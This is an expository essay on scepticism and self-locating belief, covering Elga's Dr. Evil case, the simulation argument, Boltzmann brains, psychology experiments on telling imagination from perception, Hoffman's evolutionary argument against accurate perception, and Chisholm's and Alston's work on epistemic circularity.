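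In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Elga distinguishes this *indifference principle* from the sceptic's claim that the kitchen and the vat are equally probable because they would seem the same. He imagines that Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he receives a message from people who never lie. They have made a duplicate of him in a replica of his base, the duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, and they will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga thinks that Dr. Evil should be 50 per cent confident that he is the duplicate, and should surrender.

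Elga's principle applies only to people in the same possible world whose experiences they could not tell apart. He calls it absurd to be as confident that I am a brain in a vat in some other possible world as that I am myself. I can reasonably think it very unlikely that the world contains such a brain. But once I am sure that the world contains a duplicate of me, a low prior for strange worlds no longer gives me a reason to think I am the original, because being the original and being the duplicate are possibilities within the same world.

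To defend the 50 per cent figure, Elga considers Al, whom researchers duplicate while he sleeps. They also toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, and the result makes no difference to the duplication. Al and his duplicate then wake up with the same memories and experiences. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe:

1. His confidence in heads should be 10 per cent.
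2. If he learned that he was Al, it should still be 10 per cent, since the coin has nothing to do with who he is.
3. If he learned that *either* he is Al and the coin landed heads *or* he is the duplicate and it landed tails, it should still be 10 per cent.

The second claim implies that "tails, and I am Al" is nine times as probable as "heads, and I am Al". The third implies that "tails, and I am the duplicate" is also nine times as probable as "heads, and I am Al". So the two tails possibilities are equally probable, at 45 per cent each. The two heads possibilities have 5 per cent each, so Al should be 50 per cent confident that he is the duplicate.

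Only the third claim is controversial. Elga supports it with a version in which the researchers let only one of the two wake, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails. Someone with Al's memories would wake either way, so Elga thinks that waking gives that person no evidence about how the coin landed. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would conclude that it had landed heads. But the coin lands tails nine times out of ten, and the person reasoning this way would then be the duplicate.

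Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that Elga's reasoning is circular, because it works only for someone who already accepts the indifference principle. The arithmetic supports them. If Al started out 90 per cent confident that he was Al, then waking up in this version should raise his confidence in heads to 50 per cent. Elga can still point out how often people who trust their memories in this situation would be wrong. That seems a good reason to distrust those memories, and so to accept the principle, but it does not prove the principle from weaker premises.

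In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) argues that such principles confuse risk with uncertainty. A person who knows that a coin has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads faces a known risk. Al knows of no chance process that made him the original or the duplicate, so it is not obvious that he should have any exact degree of confidence about which he is.

Bostrom also needs a stronger principle than the one Elga defends. Elga's argument applies only to exact duplicates, and I would rarely have one in an ancestor simulation because the people there would have their own lives. For cases without exact duplicates, Bostrom has to rely on the DNA comparison. That comparison is plausible when the simulated lives are much like mine, but less so if simulated people tend to differ from unsimulated ones in ways I could notice. For instance, if simulators mostly chose to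 simulate famous people, being obscure would be some evidence that I was not simulated.

### Can the simulations be counted?

The formula also requires a definite number of people to count. The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert raises a problem for this in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024; journal publication 2025). He assumes that a computer with enough memory and time could calculate anything we could measure about a universe, and that the universe could contain a computer able to run any program. He proves that such a universe could contain a complete simulation of itself, including the computer running it.

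A computer may be able to hold a full description of itself and everything else, though this seems impossible. According to a theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s, a program can obtain its own description and calculate with it. The simulation also lags behind the universe, so the computer never has to contain its own present state.

The simulated people in such a universe would also be running a simulation of themselves, and so on without end. No one could determine by measurement which level they were on. Wolpert asks how many of these copies we should count, and doubts that anyone who cannot answer this can calculate the probability of being simulated. Elga's principle does not provide an answer, because it would require equal confidence in each of infinitely many levels, and infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1.

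This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to assign a probability across all possible universes, but less so for Bostrom, who needs only a finite number of civilisations simulating their ancestors' minds. Wolpert deliberately does not address whether the physics of our universe allows the kind of computer his proof requires.

Mir Faizal and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. Slashdot's *Mathematical Proof Debunks the Idea That the Universe Is a Computer Simulation* quotes Faizal's claim that the universe cannot be a simulation because no computation can describe reality completely. This conflicts with Wolpert's first assumption. But even if Faizal is right, an ancestor simulation would only need to give its inhabitants experiences like ours, not describe reality completely.

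### Boltzmann brains

The other argument comes from the physics of disorder. *Entropy* measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system look the same from the outside, and it almost always increases because disordered arrangements vastly outnumber ordered ones. In the 1890s the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that the universe as a whole might have reached maximum entropy long ago, and that we might live in a region that became ordered by chance.

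The difficulty with this suggestion is that small fluctuations are far more common than large ones. The probability of a drop in entropy of size ΔS is proportional to e^-ΔS (Carroll 2017, *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*). A single brain requires a much smaller drop than a galaxy full of planets on which brains evolve. So in a universe of this kind, almost all observers would be *Boltzmann brains*, which form by chance, with memories of a past that never happened, and soon fall apart.

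This is more than a curiosity because physicists no longer think that the universe will simply empty out as it expands. In 1998 astronomers found that its expansion is accelerating. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a constant energy. If so, according to quantum theory, even empty space keeps a tiny temperature forever, and it may go on producing fluctuations as Boltzmann's gas does.

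Carroll roughly estimates that a Boltzmann brain would form at a rate of e^(-10^66), so low that a universe as old as ours would almost certainly contain none. But he also considers a universe that lasts for e^(10^122) seconds. Multiplying the two numbers subtracts 10^66 from the exponent 10^122, which hardly changes it, so there would be about e^(10^122) Boltzmann brains. Carroll's most generous estimate for ordinary observers, who arise in the aftermath of the Big Bang, is 10^124. On these figures, the number of Boltzmann brains depends almost entirely on whether they can form at all and how long the universe lasts, and hardly at all on how complex a brain has to be.

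Physicists disagree about whether our universe will produce Boltzmann brains, which would form through random fluctuations. Carroll and two colleagues have argued that empty space would settle into an unchanging state with a temperature but no fluctuations. Empty space might also decay into a different state before any such brains could form.

### Why not just check?

Carroll argues that having arms, legs and an office doesn't show that I am not a brain floating in space, because nearly all observers who seem to have these things would be fluctuations slightly larger than a lone brain, with an office included. Pointing a telescope at the sky and finding the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang wouldn't settle the question either, because a little radiation is far more likely to have appeared in my telescope by chance than to have been produced by a whole universe. Finding the radiation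 again a second later wouldn't help, because most observers who seem to remember looking twice would also be fluctuations.

Many physicists reject theories on which most observers are Boltzmann brains, because a typical observer would then be one, and we are not. Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, holds that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to rule out such theories. If most observers had formed by chance, most experiences would be jumbled, so orderly experiences like ours would be strong evidence against the theory.

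This requires treating myself as a random choice from all observers, which Carroll thinks would also support conclusions we should reject. He borrows an example from James Hartle and Mark Srednicki. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a trillion intelligent creatures live in Jupiter's atmosphere. If they exist, almost all intelligent beings in the solar system live on Jupiter, so by this reasoning, my being human would reduce the probability that they exist to under 1 per cent. It seems implausible that I could learn this without looking at Jupiter. Carroll thinks I should compare myself only with observers who have exactly my evidence, and in a universe full of fluctuations, far more of those would still be Boltzmann observers than ordinary ones.

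### Cognitive instability

Carroll's own objection is that such a theory undermines the reasons for believing it. I accept modern cosmology because of observations that I remember or have read about. If it implies that I am probably a chance fluctuation, then those memories and books are probably products of chance too, and I have no reason to accept the cosmology. Following the philosopher David Albert, Carroll calls such theories *cognitively unstable*, because they "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed." He recommends giving them a prior probability of zero or close to it.

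The objection does not fully support the recommendation, because a theory that I could not justifiably believe may still be true. Carroll recognises this, and says that we should reject such theories if only on pragmatic grounds. But it is strange to draw conclusions about how long the universe will last, or whether empty space will decay, from our need for trustworthy memories. Coliva's complaint about Wright's entitlements also applies to Carroll's recommendation, since an assumption does not become more likely to be true because science would be impossible without it.

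Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, state the objection more exactly. To infer the laws of physics from today's records, I have to assume that the records are reliable. If I do, I can infer from them that the universe had low entropy in the distant past, so I am almost certainly not a Boltzmann brain. If I don't, I have no reason to believe the laws on which the argument for Boltzmann brains relies. Either way, the argument gives me no reason to believe that I am one.

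They add that this fault in one argument has no bearing on whether the conclusion is true. To calculate how entropy has changed, a physicist must choose which facts to hold fixed, and the laws of physics do not determine the choice. If the only fixed fact is today's entropy, the calculation implies that entropy was higher in the past, which would make us Boltzmann brains. If the only fixed fact is the low entropy of the early universe, it implies the ordinary history. Wolpert and colleagues think we should fix everything we have good evidence for, which includes both facts. But that evidence consists of records, and the best reason to trust records is that entropy has been increasing, which we know from records. They conclude that anyone who reasons about the past must start with some assumption of this kind.

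They also describe a version of the hypothesis that escapes Carroll's objection. Suppose that entropy reached its lowest point by chance in the year 1000 and has been rising ever since. Every physics experiment would then have happened as recorded, and the evidence for the laws of physics would be sound, but the ruins of Rome would have formed by chance. Cognitive instability gives us no reason to reject this version, but there is another reason to reject it. If we trust our records in general, they point to a low-entropy Big Bang, and we have no grounds for ceasing to trust them at the year 1000. If we reason instead from how common fluctuations are, a low point today is far more probable than one a thousand years ago, which returns us to the unstable version.

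Müller thinks the problem comes from trying to work out what I should expect by counting copies of me in the universe. On his theory, the chance of what I experience next depends only on my present state, so it makes no difference how many fluctuations share that state. In *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller 2026), he debates this with Kelvin McQueen, a philosopher who believes in a fundamental physical world and objects both to the theory and to its treatment of Boltzmann brains. Most people would be reluctant to accept Müller's solution, because it works by denying that I am located in a physical world at all.

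### Does the same reply defeat the simulation argument?

Elga retells Hartry Field's story of a maintenance man who is dusting brains in vats when he notices that their computer is running a program called "Maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that many of these brains have exactly his experiences, Elga's principle implies that he is probably one of them. But in that case the program produces the images of vats he sees, and these are evidence of real vats only if the program depicts the laboratory accurately.

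The simulation argument has the same weak point. Bostrom used physics to estimate how fast computers can run, and physicists learned the laws of physics by observing this world. If this world is a simulation, they have observed the laws the simulators chose, and the simulators' own computers may obey different ones. Even if Chalmers is right that people in a simulation have mostly true beliefs about cups, those beliefs don't describe the machine that runs the simulation.

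How much of the argument survives depends on what kind of deception it leads to:

| Where I might be | What I could still trust | Does the argument for it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| A Boltzmann brain | None of my memories | No |
| A fluctuation that began in the year 1000 | Records since then, including experiments | Yes |
| A faithful ancestor simulation | The laws of physics and the general course of history | Yes |
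| A simulation with invented laws | Facts about the simulated world | No |
| A simulation of my mind alone, begun recently | Perhaps my present surroundings | No |

An ancestor simulation copies the simulators' past, so what its inhabitants discover about computers should hold for the simulators too. Someone who concludes that they live in one can therefore still rely on the evidence for that conclusion. Bostrom also gives a reason to expect that people in smaller simulations would be a minority. A full ancestor simulation contains about 100 billion people, so simulations of a single mind would have to be 100 billion times as common to account for most simulated people. Boltzmann brains are different, because the smallest fluctuations outnumber the larger ones by far more than 100 billion to one.

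But Bostrom also allows that simulators might save effort by leaving out microscopic detail until someone looks, and might edit the memory of anyone who noticed a mistake. The more they did this, the less anyone inside the simulation could rely on experiments or their own reasoning, and the closer the case would come to the unstable ones.

Bostrom's three-way conclusion is safer than any figure for the share. If I am not in a simulation, my evidence about computers is sound, and the three-way conclusion follows from it. If I am in one, my evidence may be misleading, but then the possibility that the argument raises is real. The figure of 0.999 depends on estimates that I should trust less as I become more confident that I am in a simulation.

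Suppose I followed Carroll's remedy and refused to believe any theory on which most people like me live in simulations they cannot trust. By Bostrom's reasoning, I would then have to conclude that nearly all civilisations die out early or never run such simulations. Wanting to trust my perceptions is a poor reason to draw that conclusion.

What people do with their computers would be a better guide. Bostrom notes that if we began running ancestor simulations ourselves, we would have strong evidence that civilisations survive long enough to run them and choose to do so. This evidence would not undermine itself, because even if we were in a simulation, we would have learned that a world containing people like us can produce many more such people.

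## What can science show about whether perception is accurate?

Experiments can show whether a particular experience is accurate, but not whether all of someone's experience comes from a simulation. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows what is on the screen and the participant does not. Psychologists have used this difference in knowledge to study how people tell perceiving from imagining and how often they get it wrong.

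### Mistaking a picture for a daydream

Cheves West Perky, a psychologist at Cornell University, published the most famous of these studies in 1910. Burnett (2024), in *The Eye and the Mind*, reconstructs her apparatus. A participant sat about twenty-five feet from a framed sheet of frosted glass that seemed to be part of the wall, and stared at a white dot in its centre. An experimenter asked them to imagine a tomato and describe it once they had it in mind. In a hidden room behind the glass, two assistants then slowly turned up a lamp that shone through a red filter and a tomato-shaped hole in a board. Gauze over the hole blurred its edges, and the assistants swung the board slightly to make the image waver. They repeated this with a book, a banana, an orange, a leaf and a lemon.

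Perky had measured beforehand how bright a projection had to be for someone in that chair to see it, and the assistants made the projections brighter than that. She tested three children, more than two dozen undergraduates and some graduate students in psychology. Apart from a few occasions when a noise or a glint of light revealed the trick, all of them thought they were imagining the picture. "I am imagining it all; it's all imagination," one said. Yet the projections clearly affected what they saw. Some were surprised that their banana stood upright when they had been trying to imagine one lying down, and one person who was trying to imagine a maple leaf got an elm. Participants also added details of their own, and one could read the title on the book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Perky Experiment*.

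Perky concluded from experiments that people can mistake a clearly visible picture for a mental image. This is the reverse of a hallucination, in which people mistake a product of their own minds for something in front of them.

Sydney Joelson Segal, who repeated the study in the 1960s, disagreed. Her first participants noticed the coloured patches, and she could reproduce Perky's result only after getting people to relax. She then found that the picture did not have to match what people were imagining. When she asked people to imagine the New York skyline and projected a faint tomato, several described New York at sunset. Segal concluded that the effort of imagining makes the eyes less sensitive, so the projection influenced people without their consciously seeing it.

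Robert Hopkins (2012), in *What Perky Did Not Show*, argues that the result would be unsurprising even if they did see it, because it was a crude picture of a tomato. Someone who looks at the *Mona Lisa* is aware of a woman, but the experience does not suggest that a woman is really there. In that respect, seeing a picture of a woman is more like imagining one than meeting one, so it would be easy to confuse seeing a picture with imagining.

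Segal and Hopkins give good reasons to doubt that seeing and imagining can feel exactly alike. But whether or not they can, Perky's participants were wrong about where their experience came from, because they thought they had imagined all of it when part of it came from a lamp.

### A threshold for reality

Once participants suspect that real pictures may appear, they start looking for them, which spoils further trials. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this by testing many people online with only one critical trial each.

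In each of ten trials, participants looked at flickering visual noise, imagined a set of stripes tilted to the left or right, and rated from 1 to 5 how vivid the image was. On the tenth trial, without warning, faint real stripes gradually appeared in the noise. For some people the real stripes had the tilt they were imagining, and for others they were at right angles to it. The researchers then asked participants whether there had been real stripes on the screen or only imagined ones. They recruited 400 people and excluded 128, mostly because they could not reliably tell the tilts apart when the stripes were that faint or reported the wrong tilt.

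Of the remaining 272 people, 41 per cent of those who had been imagining the same stripes said the stripes were real, compared with 25 per cent of those who had been imagining the other tilt. In the first group, people who judged the stripes real also rated their imagery on that trial as more vivid, averaging 3.12 against 2.16 for those who thought they had imagined the stripes. In a second experiment, 339 people were never shown any stripes. About 12 per cent said they had seen some, and they too rated their imagery as more vivid than the others did.

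Dijkstra and Fleming compared three explanations. Their results fit a model in which the brain adds the signals from seeing and imagining together and treats the total as real if it exceeds a threshold. If the brain kept the two signals separate, what people imagined would have made no difference to whether they called the stripes real. If it discounted whatever they were trying to imagine, as Perky's result suggests, people imagining the same stripes would have been less likely to call them real.

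Suppose the threshold is 2.5 and the faint stripes contribute 1. Someone whose imagery of the same stripes has a strength of 2 gets a total of 3 and correctly calls the stripes real. Someone with an imagery strength of 1.2 gets 2.2 and wrongly concludes that the stripes are imagined. If there are no stripes, someone with an imagery strength of 2.7 will say that there are. The same rule therefore produces both Perky's kind of mistake and the opposite one.

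Among people who were imagining the same stripes they were shown, those who mistook the real stripes for imagined ones had reported more vivid imagery on earlier trials. This does not fit a single fixed threshold, which predicts that they would have reported less vivid imagery. Perhaps people who are used to vivid images need a stronger signal before they accept it as real.

Dijkstra and Fleming's result also conflicts with Perky's. They suggest that hers may have been due to chance in a small sample, or that the threshold depends on what people think is likely. In 1910 hardly anyone would have expected a glowing picture to appear on a wall, so imagination was the obvious explanation. People surrounded by screens have less reason to rule out a real picture, and researchers reported Perky's effect less often over the century. If the second suggestion is right, Perky's participants mistook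 real pictures for imagined ones partly because they had reasonable beliefs about what could appear on a wall.

### Looking for the threshold in the brain

In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, von Rein, Kok and colleagues (2025) used brain scans to look for such a signal. According to Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain*, 26 people looked for faint stripes in visual noise while imagining stripes of the same or a different tilt. Real stripes were present half of the time. People were more likely to report stripes when they were imagining the tilt they were looking for, even if no stripes were there.

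Participants tended to report real stripes when activity was high in the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain that helps people recognise objects and faces. This was true whether the activity came from seeing or imagining. The anterior insula, a region further forward, became more active at the same time, and the researchers think it may turn the strength of the signal into a yes-or-no judgement.

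This is a correlation in a small group of people looking at very simple patterns. To show that the signal causes the judgment, researchers would have to stimulate the region and see whether things seemed more real. Dijkstra told Scientific American (*How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*) that her team plans to do this but it is technically very difficult.

The brain probably does not rely on the strength of a signal alone to tell perception from imagination. *Imagery*, a paper on the Perky effect, recounts that David Hume thought people experience vivid appearances as real and fainter ones as imaginary, and that Thomas Reid found this nonsensical. People can vividly imagine things they know to be impossible. In *How does your brain know what's real?*, Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues (2026) are testing whether the brain has a signal for reality that does not depend on vividness. Using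 existing scans of people seeing and imagining objects, they have identified some candidate regions, but have not yet shown that these regions provide such a signal.

Another possible clue is control, since people can usually summon and change a mental image at will. But Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, point out that images sometimes come to mind uninvited, and that people also exert control over perception by paying attention. They conclude that no single clue separates imagining from perceiving in every case, so the brain has to weigh several. They think the difficulty arises because the brain reuses its visual system for imagining. This lets someone work out whether a sofa will fit through a door by picturing it, using what they have learned from moving real furniture. A completely separate system for imagination could avoid the confusion,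 but it would have to duplicate that knowledge.

Feeling sure does not seem to help much either. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) asked whether people have any insight into these mistakes, and reported their answer in the paper's title, *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*.

### Hearing what one expects

Expectation can also make people hear sounds that aren't there. In *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017) used a method that goes back to a 1941 study by D. G. Ellson. Participants listened for a faint tone in white noise while a checkerboard appeared on a screen. At first the tone usually came with the checkerboard, so they learned to expect it. Over 360 trials, the researchers increasingly often made the tone too quiet to hear reliably or left it out. They counted it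 as a *conditioned hallucination* when someone reported a tone that had not been played.

The 59 participants belonged to four groups, which allowed the researchers to separate hearing voices from being ill:

| | Hear voices | Do not hear voices |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed psychotic illness | 15 | 14 |
| No diagnosed illness | 15 | 15 |

People in all four groups heard tones that were not there. Those who heard voices in daily life, with or without a diagnosis, heard these absent tones more often and were more confident that they had heard them. They detected real tones at the limit of hearing as well as the others did. During these conditioned hallucinations, the parts of the brain that respond to real tones were more active than when people correctly reported silence, which suggests that participants were hearing something and not just guessing.

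Powers and his colleagues explained the results with a model in which the brain combines an expectation, which works like a prior probability, with the evidence from the ears. Suppose a listener has learned that the checkerboard comes with a tone nine times out of ten, and then hears a noise that is three times as likely without a tone as with one. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a tone fall from 9:1 to 3:1. The listener should still be 75 per cent confident that there was a tone, and would usually be right if the tones were still coming at the old rate. A listener who gave the expectation double weight, by squaring the prior odds, would get odds of 27:1, or about 96 per cent confidence. In the researchers' own, more complicated model, people who heard voices gave more weight to their expectations than other people did. People with a psychotic illness, whether or not they heard voices, were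 slower to recognise that the link between the checkerboard and the tone was changing.

Researchers still disagree about which expectations matter in hallucinations and how people update them. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* notes that some studies point to a general expectation of hearing speech in noise rather than an unusual reliance on expectations learned in the laboratory. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* gives low priority to models in which people simply revise their expectations too slowly.

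The influence of expectation does not show that perception is unreliable, since a listener who ignored what usually happens would miss many real tones. But it means that the experience of a tone is already partly a conclusion, and that a listener with the wrong expectations can have a convincing experience of something that isn't there.

### Would evolution favour accurate perception?

These mistakes happened under difficult conditions, with faint stripes and quiet tones. Many people assume that evolution made perception accurate in ordinary conditions, because animals that misjudged cliffs and predators left fewer descendants. Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, disagrees. Natural selection favors animals that gain more from their actions, and he argues that perceptions that track these gains will usually displace perceptions that track the truth.

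Suppose an animal needs water, but too much is as bad as too little. It must repeatedly choose between two pools, each equally likely to hold any amount from 1 to 8. The animal can see only two colours, grey and blue. One kind of animal sees small amounts as grey and large amounts as blue, so its colours accurately indicate which pools hold more. The other kind sees amounts that are good for it as blue and the rest as grey.

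| Amount of water | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Accurate animal sees | grey | grey | grey | grey | blue | blue | blue | blue |
| Payoff-tuned animal sees | grey | grey | blue | blue | blue | blue | grey | grey |

For the accurate animal, grey pools and blue pools are both worth 3 on average, so seeing the colour doesn't help it choose, and it averages 3. For the payoff-tuned animal, blue pools are worth 5 on average and grey ones 1. At least one of the two pools will be blue three times out of four, so this animal averages ¾ × 5 + ¼ × 1 = 4. If the payoff determines how many offspring each animal has, the accurate kind will die out. The survivors will be unable to tell a nearly dry pool from a flooded one, because both look grey to them.

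Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, prove a general result about two strategies for choosing on the basis of uncertain signals. The "truth" strategy finds the most likely state of the world, given the signal, and uses the payoff of that state. The "fitness-only" strategy uses the average payoff over all the states that might have produced the signal, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a pool with 3 units of water has a payoff of 4, a pool with 4 units has a payoff of 6, and a pool with 1 or 8 units has a payoff of 0. One pool's signal means a 40 per cent chance that it holds 4 units, a 30 per cent chance that it holds 1 and a 30 per cent chance that it holds 8, while another pool certainly holds 3. The truth strategy assumes that the first pool holds 4 units and picks it, expecting a payoff of 6. But the first pool's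 average payoff is only 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, so the fitness-only strategy picks the second pool, which has a payoff of 4.

According to the theorem, if an animal can have n different perceptions, the fitness-only strategy strictly beats the truth strategy in at least a fraction (n − 3)/(n − 1) of all possible ways of assigning payoffs and prior probabilities to states of the world. This fraction is 80 per cent for 11 perceptions and 98 per cent for 101. Hoffman compares perceptions to the icons on a computer desktop. A blue icon in the corner of the screen helps its user open a file, although the file is neither blue nor in the corner. He thinks even space and physical objects are part of this interface.

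### Replies to the theorem

The theorem's truth strategy is handicapped because it keeps only the most likely state and discards the rest of the information in the signal. An animal that kept track of all the possibilities and their probabilities could calculate that the first pool was worth 2.4, and would do as well as the fitness-only animal. The theorem therefore shows that acting on a single best guess is a bad idea, but not that information about the world is useless to animals that know how to use it. Hoffman can answer that animals need not represent amounts of water at all, since evolution could link each signal directly to a value.

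The water example has a similar limitation. The accurate animal loses only because it has too few colours. With eight, it could recognise every amount and choose as well as any animal could.

In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2022) object that animals have more than one goal. A person may look at a stick to judge whether it would burn well or make a good weapon. The stick does not look completely different when the person's goal changes, so the same perception has to serve both purposes. In their evolutionary simulations, the difference between payoff-tuned and accurate perception disappeared as the number of independent goals grew.

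For example, suppose the two-colour animals must also sometimes wade across one of the pools, and the payoff for wading falls steadily from 7 for an amount of 1 to 0 for an amount of 8. The accurate animal does better at wading, averaging 4.5 to the other's 3.5. If drinking and wading matter equally, they tie at 3.75. If a third goal matters equally too, such as hiding underwater, and its payoff rises from 0 to 7 with the amount, the accurate animal averages 4 to the other's 3.7 or so.

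This is a good reply. Researchers have also proved that, under certain assumptions, artificial agents able to reach many different goals must have learned a model of their surroundings. But whether the reply works depends on what the goals are. If a middling amount of water were best for every purpose, the payoff-tuned colours would still win. Even when accuracy wins, the animal's colours only have to sort pools by how much water they contain. The simulations don't require water to be blue, or perceptions to include features of the world that make no difference to any goal.

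Hoffman's argument also faces an objection like the one Carroll raised against Boltzmann brains. Biologists learned about evolution by looking at fossils, finches and bacteria. If people's perceptions tell them nothing true about such things, those observations are no reason to believe that evolution happened. Hoffman replies that he needs only the abstract principle that things which copy themselves more successfully become more common, not the existence of DNA or finches. That principle is close to a mathematical truth. But to conclude anything about human perception, he also needs to know that human perception arose by this process, and the evidence for that comes from observation.

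He could instead present the argument as a *reductio*: if perception is accurate, then evolutionary theory is well supported, and if evolutionary theory is well supported, then perception is not accurate. He would then not have to rely on perception himself, but the argument would show only that at least one of its assumptions is wrong. Given what Berke and her colleagues found, the step from evolution to inaccurate perception looks weaker than the evidence for evolution.

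### Which questions can this evidence answer?

Science is most useful for the third of the three questions a person might ask about the cup on the kitchen table, whether a particular perception is accurate. Someone who thinks they heard a knock while waiting for a visitor has good reason to check, because expecting a sound makes people more likely to hear it. A strong signal is a poorer guide to what is real when something other than the world can produce it. Dijkstra and Fleming predict that virtual reality and brain stimulation could make unreal things indistinguishable from real ones.

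Scientists can say something about the second question, whether perceptions are mostly accurate, but only by taking some perceptions for granted. Powers and his colleagues could count a reported tone as a hallucination because they knew from their own eyes, ears and instruments that they had not played one. Such work can show that one sense is less reliable than another, or that a person's perception is less reliable in the dark, but it is circular to use the senses to show that the senses as a whole are reliable.

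Science can't answer the first question, whether there is a world beyond experience, because a dreamer could dream all of these experiments. Hoffman's theorem doesn't bear on it either, since it assumes a world whose states determine the payoffs. Even if he is right about everything, something outside an animal's experience can still kill it if it chooses the wrong pool.

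## Can a reasoner show that its own reasoning is reliable?

Anyone who uses the senses to show that the senses are reliable argues in a circle, and the same is true of memory, testimony and reasoning. I have to reason to argue that my reasoning is reliable. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid compared this to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him, which fails because an honest man and a liar would both say yes.

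### The regress of reasons

The ancient Greek sceptics called Pyrrhonians had a general method for producing this sort of difficulty. Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, lists five "modes" of argument that lead a person to suspend judgment. Two of them start a dispute, by pointing out that people disagree and that how a thing appears depends on who perceives it. The rest prevent anyone from settling it. Suppose someone believes that there is a cup on the table because they see it. A sceptic asks why they trust their sight, and then asks for a reason for whatever they answer. The person can only

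- go on giving new reasons forever,
- come back to a reason they have already used, or
- stop at something they assume without a reason.

Most people would stop at an assumption. Sextus objects that an opponent is then equally entitled to assume the opposite. He adds that if assuming something could establish it, we might as well assume the disputed claim itself.

Philosophers who treat the external world as a hinge can answer the first objection, because someone who assumed that there was no world could not investigate it. But this answer does not cover every assumption, since two astronomers can assume different things about a telescope's accuracy and both carry on observing. The second objection seems weaker, because a single assumption may support thousands of conclusions, and it is better to assume one thing than to assume them all.

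### The problem of the criterion

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm thought that nobody had begun to philosophise until they had faced a related puzzle and seen how unappealing every solution to it is. Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, illustrates it with an image from Descartes. I can throw the bad apples out of a pile because I already know how bad apples look, feel and taste. To sort my beliefs in the same way, I need a method for telling good beliefs from bad ones. But methods can be good or bad too, and the obvious way to find a good one is to check whether it picks out the good beliefs. I can do that only if I already know which beliefs are good.

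Chisholm separates two questions: what do we know, and how do we decide whether we know something? A sceptic says that we cannot answer either question because each requires us to answer the other first. *Methodists*, in Chisholm's sense, start with a method and use it to find out what they know, while *particularists* start with things they know and work out a method from them.

Hume was a methodist who accepted beliefs about matters of fact only if they came from experience in the right way. Chisholm objects that Hume had no reason to start with such a sweeping rule, and that it rejects good beliefs along with bad ones, leaving us knowing little more than our own sensations. Chisholm is a particularist, like Reid and Moore. He thinks he knows that he has a hand without applying any test. From cases like this he concludes that we should trust the senses unless something about a particular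 occasion suggests that they are mistaken.

Particularism fits how people find out which methods work. People accepted the thermometer because its readings matched the differences in heat they could already feel, not because of a theory of knowledge. But a believer in tea leaves could also be a particularist. She could start from her supposed knowledge that the leaves were right about her sister's marriage, and conclude that tea leaves should be trusted until shown to be unreliable. Chisholm can reply that she does not know this, whereas he does know that he has a hand. He may well be right, but any test he could offer her depends on cases she disputes.

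### Checking the senses with the senses

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks what goes wrong when someone argues from a track record that perception is reliable. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, I look and confirm it, and after many such checks we conclude that perception is reliable. We can compile this record only by using perception. A camera would not help, since somebody would have to look at the photographs. Predicting the position of every goldfinch, as astronomers predicted Neptune's before it was discovered, would not help either, because ecologists would have built their theory from observations.

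Arguments that appeal to successful scientific predictions, or to agreement between observers, also rely on the perception they are meant to justify. We find out that a prediction has come true by looking, and that other observers agree by listening to them.

Alston calls a source of belief *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises that come from that source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection, and deductive and inductive reasoning are all basic, though he does not claim to have proved it. An argument from pure reason, like the one Descartes attempted, might show that perception is reliable, but it could not show that reason is.

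The premises of the track-record argument are only reports about things like goldfinches, so they do not include its conclusion that perception is reliable. The argument is circular because anyone who gives it must rely on perception to accept the premises. Alston calls this *epistemic circularity* and argues that it does not make the argument useless. Suppose, as dogmatists later held, that seeming to see a goldfinch is enough to justify believing that there is one. Then I do not need to be justified in believing that perception is reliable before I accept the premises. I can accept them, infer that perception is reliable, and so become justified in believing it for the first time.

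Alston also argues that perception can justify beliefs without people first having to justify its reliability. Suppose seeming to see a goldfinch can justify my belief that one is there only if I am also justified in thinking that such experiences are reliable. By the same reasoning, the experience and that second belief can together justify the first only if I am also justified in thinking that this combination is reliable, and so on without end. Since the requirement has to be dropped at some point, Alston sees no reason not to drop it at the start and let the experience justify the belief by itself.

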